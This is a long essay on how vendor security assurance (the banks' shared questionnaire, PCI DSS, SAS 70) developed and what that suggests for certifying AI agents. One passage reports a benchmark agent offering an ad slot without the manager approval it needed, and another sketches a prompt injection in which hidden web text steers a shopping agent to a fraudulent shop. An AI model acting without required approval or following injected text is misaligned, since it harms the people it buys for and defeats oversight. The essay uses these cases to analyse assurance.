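# How security questionnaires and certifications emerged in cloud markets, and what that predicts for AI agents

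## What assurance regimes are and why buyers ask for them

Assurance is evidence, usually from someone other than the vendor, that a product or organisation meets stated criteria. Businesses want it most when they cannot inspect what they are buying. Cloud customers can inspect little of the software they use because it runs on the vendor's computers, and it often holds their data. *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (Lee, 2025) dates the practice of sending vendors lists of security questions to the late 1990s. Many companies now ask for audit reports and certificates too. A market has an assurance regime when criteria, assessors, reports and buyer habits together make such evidence expected.

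The AI assurance market is young. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the British market has more than 524 companies, but that firms offering independent, third-party assessment are a fairly small part of it.

### Buying a refund agent

Companies already sell AI agents that handle customer refunds. DeepL, best known for translation software, describes one that reads the support ticket, verifies the customer's account, checks the request against policy and executes the refund. A retailer considering such an agent would want to know how often the agent pays people it shouldn't, whether a customer can persuade it to break the refund policy, and where the account data goes. The retailer can't learn these things from a sales demonstration.

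An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, for example to send email, run code or issue refunds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment as well as converse, and cope with under-specified instructions. Fortune recounts that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The chatbot could only talk, but an agent with the same mistaken policy and access to the payment system could pay the refunds.

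Ordinary cloud software mostly responds the same way to the same input, but an agent may not. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workdays, running each task three times. The best agent solved 84.0% of tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, the agent worked as a television programming director and had to get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. It passed every check on one run but offered the slot without approval on the other two. The product can also change after the buyer has bought it. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which most of the vendors do not make themselves. When the model's developer updates it, the agent's behaviour can change even though the vendor has not touched its own code, and the retailer may not be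 told.

### Why good vendors and bad ones look alike

Suppose two vendors offer the retailer a refund agent. One has tested its agent hard and capped what it can pay out; the other has done neither. Their websites probably read much the same. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of their 30 agents came with no published internal safety results, and 23 with no information on third-party testing. (They looked only at public material. A large customer can often get more under a confidentiality agreement, but it has to ask, and then it has to judge the answer.)

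Suppose a careful vendor's agent is worth $100,000 a year to the retailer and costs $70,000 to supply, while a careless vendor's agent is worth $20,000, after the losses it causes, and costs $15,000. If half the vendors are careless and the retailer can't tell which, it will pay no more than the average value of $60,000. The careful vendors can't supply at that price, so they leave. Only careless vendors remain, and the most anyone will now pay is $20,000. With these invented figures, the careful vendors leave once careless ones exceed 37.5% of the market. If the careless agents did more damage than they were worth, the retailer would then refuse to buy at all.

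The argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which used second-hand cars. In its example, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p*, only owners of cars worth *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. Buyers value that car at three quarters of *p*, so they won't pay *p* for it. No car changes hands at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier on Security, 2007) uses the same model to explain why mediocre security products beat good ones.

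One objection to applying *The Market for Lemons* here is that it assumes the seller knows the car's quality. *The Market for Silver Bullets*, an essay on the economics of security, rejects that assumption for security goods because the seller lacks information too. I find this objection hard to dismiss for agents that behave differently from one run to the next, since even a careful vendor may not know its own error rate. If so, an assessment has to produce new information, not just reveal what the seller already knows, as it would in Akerlof's market.

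### What a signal has to do

Akerlof listed some remedies that markets produce on their own: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. These help less when a young vendor is selling a new kind of product, because it has no brand yet and its guarantee is worth no more than the money it has to back it. The retailer could inspect every candidate itself, but that quickly gets expensive, like taking twenty used cars to a mechanic, a comparison made on Adam Shostack's blog.

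The remaining option is evidence that the vendor pays for and the buyer can check. In the invented example, suppose an assessment costs $10,000 a year and raises the price of an agent that passes to $90,000. The careful vendor now clears $10,000 and stays in business. A careless vendor clears $5,000 without the assessment, but would clear $65,000 if it could pass without improving its product. The fee therefore matters less than how much it costs to pass undeservedly. When that is expensive, the higher price encourages vendors to improve their products; otherwise it encourages them to fake a pass.

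A quality label can be useful, up to a point, even if some bad products earn it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 judgements each about skin images, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. Participants could delegate any judgement to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label that all the good systems and a third of the bad ones had earned.

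When three of the ten systems were bad, a system with a favourable label was good seven times in eight. That fell to two times in three with six bad systems, and one time in four with nine. The gain in correct answers also shrank, from about 1.2 in every ten judgements with three bad systems to 0.8 with six, and was not statistically significant with nine. Another group facing nine bad systems had full information and could identify the good one with certainty, but still delegated only 58% of their judgements. The participants were online volunteers playing for small sums at a fixed price, and vendors could not leave the market or get a label by cheating, so the experiment covers only how buyers behave.

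### Four kinds of evidence, and who pays for them

Most schemes check controls, meaning specific safeguards such as two-factor login. They differ in who vouches for whom.

| | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor, answering a buyer's list of questions | The vendor's own security practices | Nobody pays an assessor; vendor and buyer each bear their own staff time |
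| Attestation | An accountant, in a signed opinion | Whether the vendor's description of its controls is fair and the controls meet set criteria | The vendor pays the accounting firm |
| Certification | A certification body | Whether an organisation or product meets a published standard, pass or fail | The vendor pays the certification body |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Whether an assessor is competent and independent | The assessor pays the accreditation body |

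Suppose the refund agent's vendor claims that a person approves every refund above $200. On a questionnaire, the vendor would simply answer "yes". An accountant would examine the approval process, perhaps by sampling large refunds, and give an opinion. A certification body would check the process against its standard and pass or fail it. An accreditation body would assess the certification body rather than the agent.

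The word "attestation" can be confusing because it has a broad and a narrow meaning. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, follows the international vocabulary, in which an attestation is any statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. This includes a supplier's declaration about its own product as well as certification, which comes from a third party. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for opinions such as those in SOC 2 reports on a service provider's controls. None of these statements is a promise to pay if things go wrong. Under the current international definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

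Carnahan and Phelps consider self-declaration suitable where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter false claims, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. A security questionnaire is similar but less formal, and buyers seem not to trust it much. Lee cites reports that only 34% of professionals who manage vendor risk believe the answers they get. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) favours outside assessors because they can reduce conflicts of interest, though some conflict remains. According to slides from NIST, an independent assessor has no stake in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment.

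### Ten thousand reviews

Suppose 100 retailers each consider the same 100 vendors, and each retailer writes its own questionnaire. The vendors then have 10,000 questionnaires to complete. If the retailers all accept one common questionnaire, each vendor completes it once, for a total of 100. Lee, writing for Vanta, which has a commercial interest in replacing questionnaires, estimates that each one takes 5 to 15 hours. At that rate, the vendors would spend 50,000 to 150,000 hours on separate questionnaires, or 500 to 1,500 hours on the common one.

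The saving is smaller in practice because buyers draw up shortlists. If each retailer considers five vendors, sharing cuts the number of questionnaires from 500 to 100. The retailers' work shrinks less, because between them they still have 500 sets of answers to read and assess, unless someone they all trust checks each vendor once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies and government agencies could similarly rely on shared, independent assessments of the most advanced AI systems instead of each attempting its own.

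### Who might start a regime

Buyers who want to cut costs are the obvious candidates to write a common questionnaire format, but each would rather someone else did the work. A security practitioner writing in SC Magazine's *Risk management* column complained of filling out "hundreds of dissimilar spreadsheets" and asked colleagues about a common format. They agreed that one was needed, but almost all declined to help write it, though they would be happy to have it.

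A payment network, an online marketplace or a very large customer can overcome this because it controls access to a market. It can put a requirement in its contracts, and vendors that don't meet it lose the business.

Regulators can require independent checks by law. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of children's products in the United States, which must be independently tested under Consumer Product Safety Commission rules. Regulators can also leave the checking to others. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories and audits them.

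Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have reason to inspect a firm closely before setting a price. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on certifying that firms keep human skills in reserve as AI improves, assumes that only the underwriter can inspect a firm's competence directly. Clients then learn some of what the underwriter found, because insurance terms appear in tenders and procurement packs. In the model, inspection makes the firm's own pledge of quality cheaper and more precise, but the pledge adds little once clients can infer the underwriter's view from the terms.

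A gatekeeper probably moves fastest because it needs nobody's agreement, and insurers probably move slowly because they prefer to set prices from past claims. This is a guess that still needs to be checked against actual dates.

### Five milestones

Five dates make it possible to compare schemes as different as a shared spreadsheet and a government programme:

1. The trigger is the event, or the build-up of cost, that led someone to start work on the scheme.
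2. The first published version marks the point at which vendors and buyers could read the criteria.
3. The first independent assessment is the first time someone other than the vendor checked a vendor against those criteria. A scheme that runs on self-completed questionnaires may never get this far.
4. Default demand begins when large buyers ask for the evidence as a matter of course.
5. The first publicised failure is the first publicly reported breach, fraud or comparable failure at a vendor that had passed.

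Default demand is the hardest to date because the habit spreads over years, so the date is often a range. The evidence for it is in contract terms and purchasing rules. The failure date also needs care, because a failure does not by itself prove the assessment wrong. A vendor can pass fairly in January and suffer a breach in June, or the breach can occur in a system the assessor never examined. A late failure date may also mean only that nobody reported an earlier failure.

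## The banks' shared questionnaire

In the mid-2000s, large American banks wrote a common questionnaire despite the usual reluctance to do so, probably because their supervisors already required them to check their vendors. Under federal guidelines on protecting customer information, a bank had to investigate a technology vendor before hiring it, put security terms in the contract and monitor the vendor afterwards. The supervisors also published a handbook on outsourcing in June 2004.

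Bank regulators were less clear about what evidence would satisfy them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), for example, told its examiners to consider the guidelines when planning an examination, but gave them no detailed steps for testing a bank's controls over its vendors. Banks therefore had to guess what an examiner would want to see, and different banks sent the same vendor different questions.

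### Six banks and five vendors

JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, U.S. Bancorp, Bank of America and Bank of New York set out to replace these separate lists. They worked with the Big Four accounting firms through BITS, the technology arm of a trade association for large financial companies. According to Finovate's *Data Security Standards Set by Major Financial Institutions*, they developed a programme in 2004 and piloted it in 2005. The pilot vendors included IBM and Yodlee, which gathers customers' account data from many banks. The programme later became known as Shared Assessments.

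*Big Banks Ally for Data Security Program* (Vaas, 2006) reported that vendors were getting inconsistent and often redundant requests, while banks spent staff time chasing details that the vendors had left out. Data breaches made the work more urgent. An IBM executive told Vaas that the issue "really came to life" with California's 2003 legislation requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. Finovate cites an estimate that the breaches of 2005 exposed as many as 52 million customer records, and says they drove the payment processor CardSystems Solutions out of business.

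The six banks wanted to cut costs, and they were also big enough to insist that vendors share their security information. A spokeswoman for the Santa Fe Group, the consultancy that helped BITS run the programme, told Finovate that a bank would very likely not work with a vendor that refused. The banks still took about two years to go from starting work to publishing a document.

### An on-site test and the questions left over

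The group started with a test rather than a questionnaire. It drafted a set of "agreed upon procedures", an accounting format in which the assessor carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the findings. Bank Systems & Technology's *All Together Now* gives an example: the assessor compares the number of wireless networks a vendor says it has with the number on site.

Accountants class this as attestation work, but the resulting report contains no opinion, unlike a SOC 2 report. In *Hands-On Assessment*, Jones, a consultant at the Santa Fe Group, explains that the report records only whether each feature of a control is present or absent. Jones considers this essential for sharing. A bank that sends a vendor its payroll and a bank that sends the same vendor marketing leaflets can read the same findings and reach different conclusions. Two competent assessors should also report the same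 findings, since neither has to judge whether the controls are good enough. A later version of the assessment had 72 procedures.

Many questions the group wanted to ask did not suit an on-site check. In a separate history of the programme, Jones recalls that the drafters put them in a "parking lot". In the second week of February 2006, BITS released the on-site procedures along with a second document for the leftover questions, titled "Supplemental Information Gathering". A mailing-list post, *Financial Institution Shared Assessments Program (FISAP)* (Rasmussen, 2006), lists the procedures at 37 pages and the supplement at 49.

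By July 2006 a committee had completely rebuilt the supplement. Rasmussen announced version 2.0, now called Standardized Information Gathering (SIG), an Excel workbook of closed-ended questions that a bank could use in place of its own questionnaire. Jones dates the finished product to 2007, when the third version was available for free.

### What the vendors expected to save

By October 2006 more than 30 financial institutions had joined the programme, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. InternetNews' *Financial Firms Join Security Audit Program* reported early estimates of the savings. The chief executive of Iron Mountain, which stores records for banks, said the company now completed one 1,600-question audit instead of answering one question a thousand times. Yodlee estimated a vendor's saving from a shared audit at $100,000 or more. The programme expected to complete 12 audits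 in 2007.

Yodlee's security officer described a typical vendor as one with 100 clients that answers 100 questionnaires a year, in which 80% of the questions are similar. These figures were illustrative. If each questionnaire had 200 questions, the vendor would write 20,000 answers a year. If the clients adopted a common form for the 160 similar questions and each kept its other 40, the vendor would write 160 answers once and 4,000 separately. Its work would fall by 79%, but nearly all of what remained would come from the clients' own questions.

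Shared Assessments later made a similar estimate in a 2023 marketing brochure, using a hypothetical vendor that faces 50 assessments and spends eight hours on each, at $50 an hour. In this example, the SIG cuts the total cost from $20,000 to $5,000, but the vendor still spends two hours on each assessment.

### Why the questionnaire spread further than the test

The questionnaire was much cheaper to use than an on-site test, which requires paying an assessor to visit the vendor. The SIG needed only the vendor's own staff, and at first it was free to obtain. By Shared Assessments' own count, more than 500 organisations and partners licensed it by 2023, and tens of thousands of clients and vendors accepted it. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12 audits planned for 2007, but the difference in scale is large.

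Buyers and vendors also used the SIG in ways its drafters had not planned. Jones describes buyers sending a shorter version, the SIG Lite, to decide whether a potential vendor deserved a closer look, or using only the sections relevant to the service. Vendors included completed copies in their sales proposals and used the form to vet their own suppliers.

Buyers also split up the on-site procedures. Some chose individual procedures from the list, and others added them to their own on-site audit packages. Here the result was different, because a vendor tested this way had no single report that every bank would accept. According to Pivot Point Security's *Shared Assessments Program*, the procedures still exist under a new name, the Standardized Control Assessment.

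Closed questions helped the SIG spread because software can process the answers. A buyer can load an "Ideal Response Key" and get a list of every answer that conflicts with it. But a vendor can often guess the ideal response. A vendor asked whether it encrypts customer data, for example, knows that the buyer wants a yes.

### Whether buyers believe the answers

The programme was designed to supplement the SIG with on-site procedures in at least some cases. Jones calls this model "trust-but-verify", with the SIG as the trust and the on-site procedures as the verification. The SIG spread further than those procedures, so many buyers probably had only the questionnaire.

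They don't seem to have been comfortable with it. The 34% figure that Lee repeats suggests that about two thirds of the people who read questionnaires for a living doubt the answers, though it measures their confidence rather than the accuracy of the answers. To learn how often vendors answer wrongly, someone would have to compare completed questionnaires with on-site findings at the same vendors, as the wireless-network check does for a single answer.

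The form is still useful despite low confidence in its answers. A vendor has little reason to invent a weakness, so a buyer can usually believe an answer that hurts the sale. The SIG Lite is therefore a reasonable way to reject weak vendors that answer honestly. It is much less useful for telling a careful vendor from a careless one that ticks the same boxes. In the refund-agent example, both would say that a person approves every large payment.

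A bank also has a reason to collect answers it doubts. It must be able to show an examiner that it looked into the vendor, and a completed questionnaire is a dated record that it asked.

### Why banks kept adding questions

The complaint in SC Magazine about dissimilar spreadsheets came after the SIG was available. The spreadsheets still varied partly because vendors differ. SC Magazine's columnist thought a payroll processor needed a far longer review than a supplier that handles only public records, and proposed a common set of topics with varying depth. The SIG's sections allow this only if buyers agree to stay within them.

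I suspect responsibility matters more than the design of the form. The bank still has to answer to its supervisor if a vendor loses customer data, whoever wrote the questionnaire. If an examiner finds a gap, it doesn't help the bank much that other banks left the same one. A bank can add a question with almost no effort, and the vendor does most of the work of answering it. So a common form tends to become a minimum that each bank adds to.

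The additions can also conflict. SC Magazine's columnist described assessments so detailed that a vendor had to hand over restricted documents to satisfy one part, and doing so would make it fail another.

### Two utilities for the same problem

Even with a common form, each bank still has to collect and read vendors' answers itself. Two later ventures tried to share the answers too. In each, a central company would gather a vendor's information once and supply it to many banks.

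The data company Markit launched the first, Know Your Third Party (KY3P), in October 2015. Markit's *Barclays, HSBC and Morgan Stanley partner to design new service* described it as a central data hub for vetting and monitoring vendors. Goldman Sachs later joined Barclays, HSBC and Morgan Stanley in taking an equity stake. By then KY3P had more than 75 customers and 15,000 vendor profiles, according to IHS Markit's *Industry standardization and market adoption bolster platform success*.

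The second, TruSight, followed in November 2017. Its launch announcement names the founders in its title, *American Express, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo Form Industry Consortium*. TruSight offered to validate vendors' information through remote and on-site assessments and to store the results for institutions of all sizes. Banking Exchange's *BNY Mellon joins vendor risk consortium TruSight* reports that the bank became a fifth backer in 2018.

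Four of TruSight's five backers had helped found the 2006 programme, counting BNY Mellon as the successor to Bank of New York. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which backed KY3P, had joined the programme that October. Many of the same banks were therefore paying for a second attempt about a decade after the first. Forrester's *Lacking Smart Third-Party Risk Regulation* blamed regulators for continuing to push for stronger oversight without offering real standards or tools. It added that technology had mostly helped large companies send their vendors hundreds of questions more efficiently.

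Having two utilities weakened the case for either, because a vendor that sold to both Bank of America and Barclays could face two central assessments on top of whatever each bank still asked directly. The rivalry ended when S&P Global, which by then owned KY3P, bought TruSight, effective 1 January 2023. S&P Global did not disclose the price, so we can't tell from the sale whether the banks got their money back. Morgan Lewis (2023), the law firm that advised TruSight, confirmed that TruSight would combine with KY3P. S&P Global still sells KY3P and now also markets it to energy and utility companies (S&P Global, *Streamline Your Risk Assessment Process*).

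The duplication continued, and on 21 July 2026 the FDIC drafted a plan for a voluntary standards body and a certification programme. An assessor would check a vendor's information once, and many banks would reuse the result. The plan would standardise only portions of a bank's review (PYMNTS, *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence*, 2026). In *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, Mittal (2026) calls the plan valuable but objects that it cannot cover the risks specific to one bank working with one vendor. If Mittal is right, banks will keep adding questions under the new scheme too.

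In November 2026 the financial sector got another voluntary body for streamlining vendor assessments, the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, as Jaeger reported in *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (2026). Supervisors were meanwhile revising their guidance on vendors, and had asked for comments in September and extended the deadline in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

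### The five milestones

The first assessments by someone other than the vendor took place during the pilot, before BITS had published its criteria. The failure milestone does not really apply, because neither document produces a pass that a breach could discredit. The SIG records a vendor's answers, and the procedures record an assessor's findings.

| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
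| Trigger | 2004–2005 | Banks and vendors tired of duplicated reviews, and the breaches of 2005 added urgency |
| First published version | February 2006 | BITS released the on-site procedures and the supplemental questions |
| First independent assessment | 2005 | BITS tried out its method at five vendors |
| Default demand by large buyers | From 2006 for the founding banks; no clear date for the wider market | The founders planned to hold vendors to common guidelines, but banks went on asking their own questions |
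| First publicised failure | Not applicable | Neither document gives a vendor a pass |

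## The payment card security standard

Each bank behind the shared questionnaire could turn away a vendor, but Visa and Mastercard could go further and stop a shop from taking their cards. They used that threat to impose the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) on every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Unlike the SIG, a PCI DSS assessment results in a pass or a fail.

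### One standard from separate programmes

Visa released security rules for online merchants in October 1999, according to the payments company PayJunction, which also cites an estimate of $1.5 billion in online fraud for 2000. Mastercard had its own programme, Site Data Protection, according to Verizon. A shop that took both cards therefore had to follow two sets of rules.

The two companies then agreed on common requirements, and version 1.0 of PCI DSS appeared on 15 December 2004. Visa's *Security Standards* lists 12 basic requirements, starting with a firewall and a ban on keeping equipment's default passwords. PwC's *Risk & Controls Solutions* estimates that these break down into more than 200 controls.

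On 7 September 2006, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded a council to run the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) announced version 1.1 and a single approval process for assessors, which all five brands would recognise. The council had no power to punish anyone, and each brand kept its own compliance programme.

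### How a rule reaches a shop

Visa's rules bind banks, and reach merchants only through them. The bank that handles a merchant's card payments, known as the acquirer, is contractually responsible for the merchant's compliance, as Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program* explained in 2006. Enforcement runs in four steps:

1. The card brand sets a deadline for acquirers to show that their merchants comply.
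2. The acquirer collects proof from each merchant. The merchant's yearly number of transactions determines its level, and the level determines what proof it must give.
3. If the merchant misses the deadline, the brand fines the acquirer.
4. The acquirer recovers the money from the merchant, as American Banker expected acquirers to do in 2007.

Beyond fines, a card brand can revoke a merchant's right to accept its cards. IAPP (2007), an association of privacy professionals, called this "a virtual death sentence for many businesses".

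The threat worked slowly. By March 2006, fifteen months after the standard appeared, only about 12% of the largest US merchants had validated their compliance by supplying the required proof. Visa fined banks $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006. In December 2006 it added up to $20 million in rewards for acquirers and set deadlines of 30 September 2007 for the largest merchants and 31 December for mid-sized ones, according to a release that insideARM reprinted. After those dates, acquirers had to pay $25,000 a month for each large merchant that was late and $5,000 for each mid-sized one.

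A year of fines comes to $300,000, which isn't much for a big retailer. For a merchant with six million Visa transactions, it is five cents a sale. The bigger threat was probably higher interchange, the fee on each card payment that goes to the shopper's bank. From October 2007, Visa reserved its lower interchange tiers for compliant merchants. If the same merchant's average sale were $50, paying a tenth of a percentage point more would cost it another $300,000.

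Visa also softened its penalties as the deadline approached, quietly circulating memos about the changes, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*. Under one concession that American Banker described, an acquirer could get back three months of the higher fees if its merchants complied by September 2008. Some of the sales firms that sign up merchants suspected competitors of playing down PCI DSS to win business.

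### What the compliance rates measured

The table combines rates for the end of 2007, which eWeek took from Visa documents, with June 2015 figures from Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status*.

| Merchant level | Visa transactions a year | US merchants, 2015 | Share of Visa transactions, 2015 | Validated, end of 2007 | Validated, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | 476 | 50% | 77% | 95% |
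| 2 | 1 to 6 million | 1,088 | 13% | 62% | 93% |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | 3,586 | Under 5% | 54% | 67% |
| 4 | Other merchants under 1 million | About 5 million | 32% | "Low" | "Moderate" |

The compliance rate among the largest merchants had risen from 12% in March 2006 to 36% that December and 65% in October 2007. In a January 2008 release on insideARM, Visa credited the rise to its incentives, education and fines. But eWeek reported that the 77% excluded 38 of the 364 largest merchants, which Visa had given a later deadline. Visa had also excluded 302 of the 1,011 mid-sized merchants. If none of the excluded merchants had complied, the true rates were about 69% for the largest merchants and 43% for the mid-sized ones.

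On the corrected figure, compliance among the largest merchants rose by a little under three percentage points a month in 2007. It had risen at about the same pace between March and December 2006, before the new programme began, so Visa's explanation is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers. The programme may still have helped, because the merchants that were not yet compliant in 2007 probably had more work to do and might have stalled without it.

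Digital Transactions reported that Visa had no network-wide requirement for small merchants to validate their compliance, because collecting data from so many varied businesses was too difficult. One payments executive guessed that their rate of validated compliance was below 10%. Visa could press banks about a few hundred large retailers, but it had far less influence over the millions of small shops that handled almost a third of its transactions.

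### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. On 20 January 2009 it announced that criminals had broken into its systems. Electronic Payments International reported that Visa removed Heartland from its public list of compliant companies but let it keep processing payments under strict conditions. Heartland passed again that spring, and Visa put it back on the list on 4 May, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2009). In a settlement with Visa, Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

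Visa may have chosen not to expel Heartland because the shops that relied on Heartland would have needed another processor. If so, the threat of expulsion is weakest against the companies whose failures do the most damage.

The retailer Target was breached even sooner after being certified. Its finance chief, Mulligan, told the Senate in writing that the security firm Trustwave had certified it as compliant on 20 September 2013. The breach began in November, six to ten weeks later. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that the thieves took about 40 million card numbers and personal information on up to 70 million customers. By April 2014 the breach had cost Target $61 million, and a Senate committee report had concluded that the company missed opportunities to prevent it. Digital Transactions placed Target on a growing list of retailers and processors that said they had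 passed an annual inspection and then reported a breach within a year.

### Testing the card brands' defence

Visa replied that forensic reviews had indicated that "no compromised entity has actually been in full compliance" at the time of its breach. Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, reproduced the statement after the Heartland breach.

The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that non-compliance leads to breaches. Visa's rules require a company to comply fully at all times with about 200 controls. If a company meets each control on 99% of days and the lapses are independent, it will meet all 200 on only 13% of days. An investigator visiting on a random day would therefore find a lapse 87% of the time, whether or not anyone had broken in. If each control were in place on 99.9% of days, the investigator would still find a lapse 18% of the time. To learn whether non-compliance leads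 to breaches, someone would have to inspect, just as thoroughly, similar companies that had not been breached. A lapse that the thieves demonstrably used would also be better evidence than one with no known link to the breach.

Some requirements are also loose enough to make the claim true by definition. The standard's first requirement is to maintain a firewall configuration "to protect data". If thieves got the data, an investigator could conclude that the configuration did not protect it.

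Under its *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*, Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. One such finding would refute the 2009 claim if someone made it today. The acquirer has good reason to look for one because it has to pay the penalty. Visa could let outsiders test the claim by publishing the number of waivers and the findings behind them.

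Visa conceded in the same statement that compliance was no guarantee against a breach. According to a post on the BreachExchange mailing list, a Trustwave executive told a House hearing in February 2014 that it was a "common misconception" to think of PCI DSS as a catch-all for security. If both were right, thieves should occasionally get into a fully compliant company. If investigators never found a breached company compliant, that would be better evidence of how they judge compliance than of how well the standard works.

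The defence also does little to help anyone who relied on the pass. A shop choosing a processor in the summer of 2008 could know only that Heartland had passed in April. Heartland may have lapsed afterwards, or the assessor, who is paid by the company being assessed, may have missed something. The shop could not have known which, and in either case it would have been wrong to conclude from the pass that Heartland was compliant that summer.

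### Who could set terms for shopping agents

An AI agent that shops needs a way to pay, so whoever controls the card credentials could first demand evidence about the agent. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to control the rules for authenticating agents and authorising their payments. In *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), a payments executive calls this a "land grab for infrastructure standards".

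So far the networks mostly want to know who an agent is acting for and what it has permission to buy. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, initially for its own network. Agents using the protocol carry a cryptographic signature that, according to Visa, lets merchants tell them from other bots. In European trials under its Agentic Ready programme, Visa also used passkeys, which replace passwords, to link each purchase to a verified person and an explicit instruction. The programme uses live cards and real merchants, but Visa designed it to prepare banks and payment partners rather than to examine agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa published a wider framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026.

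Mastercard released a virtual card for agents on 17 September 2026. Cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require their approval for each purchase. A record called Verifiable Intent shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a similar scope. Its latest version lets an agent follow instructions given in advance and buy with no person present, for example when concert tickets go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026). In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that developed passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both into a common specification (FIDO Alliance, 2026). *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes that specification as still in development. FIDO already certifies other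 products, so it could later test agents too.

EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has put its own draft framework out for comment. It would let merchants, banks and networks see what a shopper had authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol (Adams, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, 2026). The card brands are pooling their rules earlier than they did for PCI DSS, though through several separate efforts.

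A signature and a record of permission do not show that an agent behaves well. Suppose a shopper asks for running shoes under $100, and text hidden on a web page (a prompt injection attack) steers the agent to a fraudulent shop selling a pair for $90. The signature is valid, the shopper gave permission and the price is within the limit. A list of approved retailers would stop this purchase, but the agent could still make a bad choice at an approved retailer. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once they include defined technical requirements, common tests and evidence. The networks have made most progress on the technical requirements.

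They also have not settled who pays. PCI DSS was enforceable because Visa could fine an acquirer for its merchant's failings. Mastercard told Sataua that shoppers would keep their existing card protections, but did not say who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions. The networks have nobody to fine until they name a bank or developer that must pay.

The threat of exclusion may not worry agent developers much yet either. In a survey of British and American fashion shoppers that Sataua cites, only 7% would let an AI assistant buy without their approval, even under conditions they had set. Developers may also find other ways to pay. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen companies, including Visa and Mastercard, have joined Rain, a stablecoin firm, to standardise how agents get authorisation. (A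 stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a steady value.) Card networks also have little hold over the many agents that never buy anything, such as those that write code or answer email.

### The five milestones

Default demand is easier to date here than for the banks' questionnaire, because Visa published its deadlines.

| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1999–2000 | Online card fraud grew, and the brands started separate security programmes |
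| First published version | 15 December 2004 | Visa and Mastercard's common requirements appeared as PCI DSS 1.0 |
| First independent assessment | Probably by March 2006; no exact date | Visa counted about 12% of the largest US merchants as validated |
| Default demand by large buyers | September 2007 for the largest US merchants, December 2007 for mid-sized ones | Visa's deadlines took effect, with monthly fines on acquirers; here the card network made the demand, not a buyer |
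| First publicised failure | By January 2009 | Heartland, which had passed in April 2008, announced its breach |

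## From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Visa could make shops follow its rules by fining their banks, but no single company had that kind of power over every cloud vendor. Vendors and their customers instead made do with SAS 70 reports, which accountants already produced for a different purpose, until the accountants created SOC 2, which was more suitable.

### A financial report becomes a sales tool

In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. If a company pays its staff through an outside payroll firm, for example, the company's auditor needs to know whether the payroll figures are reliable but can't easily inspect the payroll firm. Under SAS 70, another auditor examined the payroll firm's controls and wrote a report that the auditors of all the payroll firm's clients could rely on.

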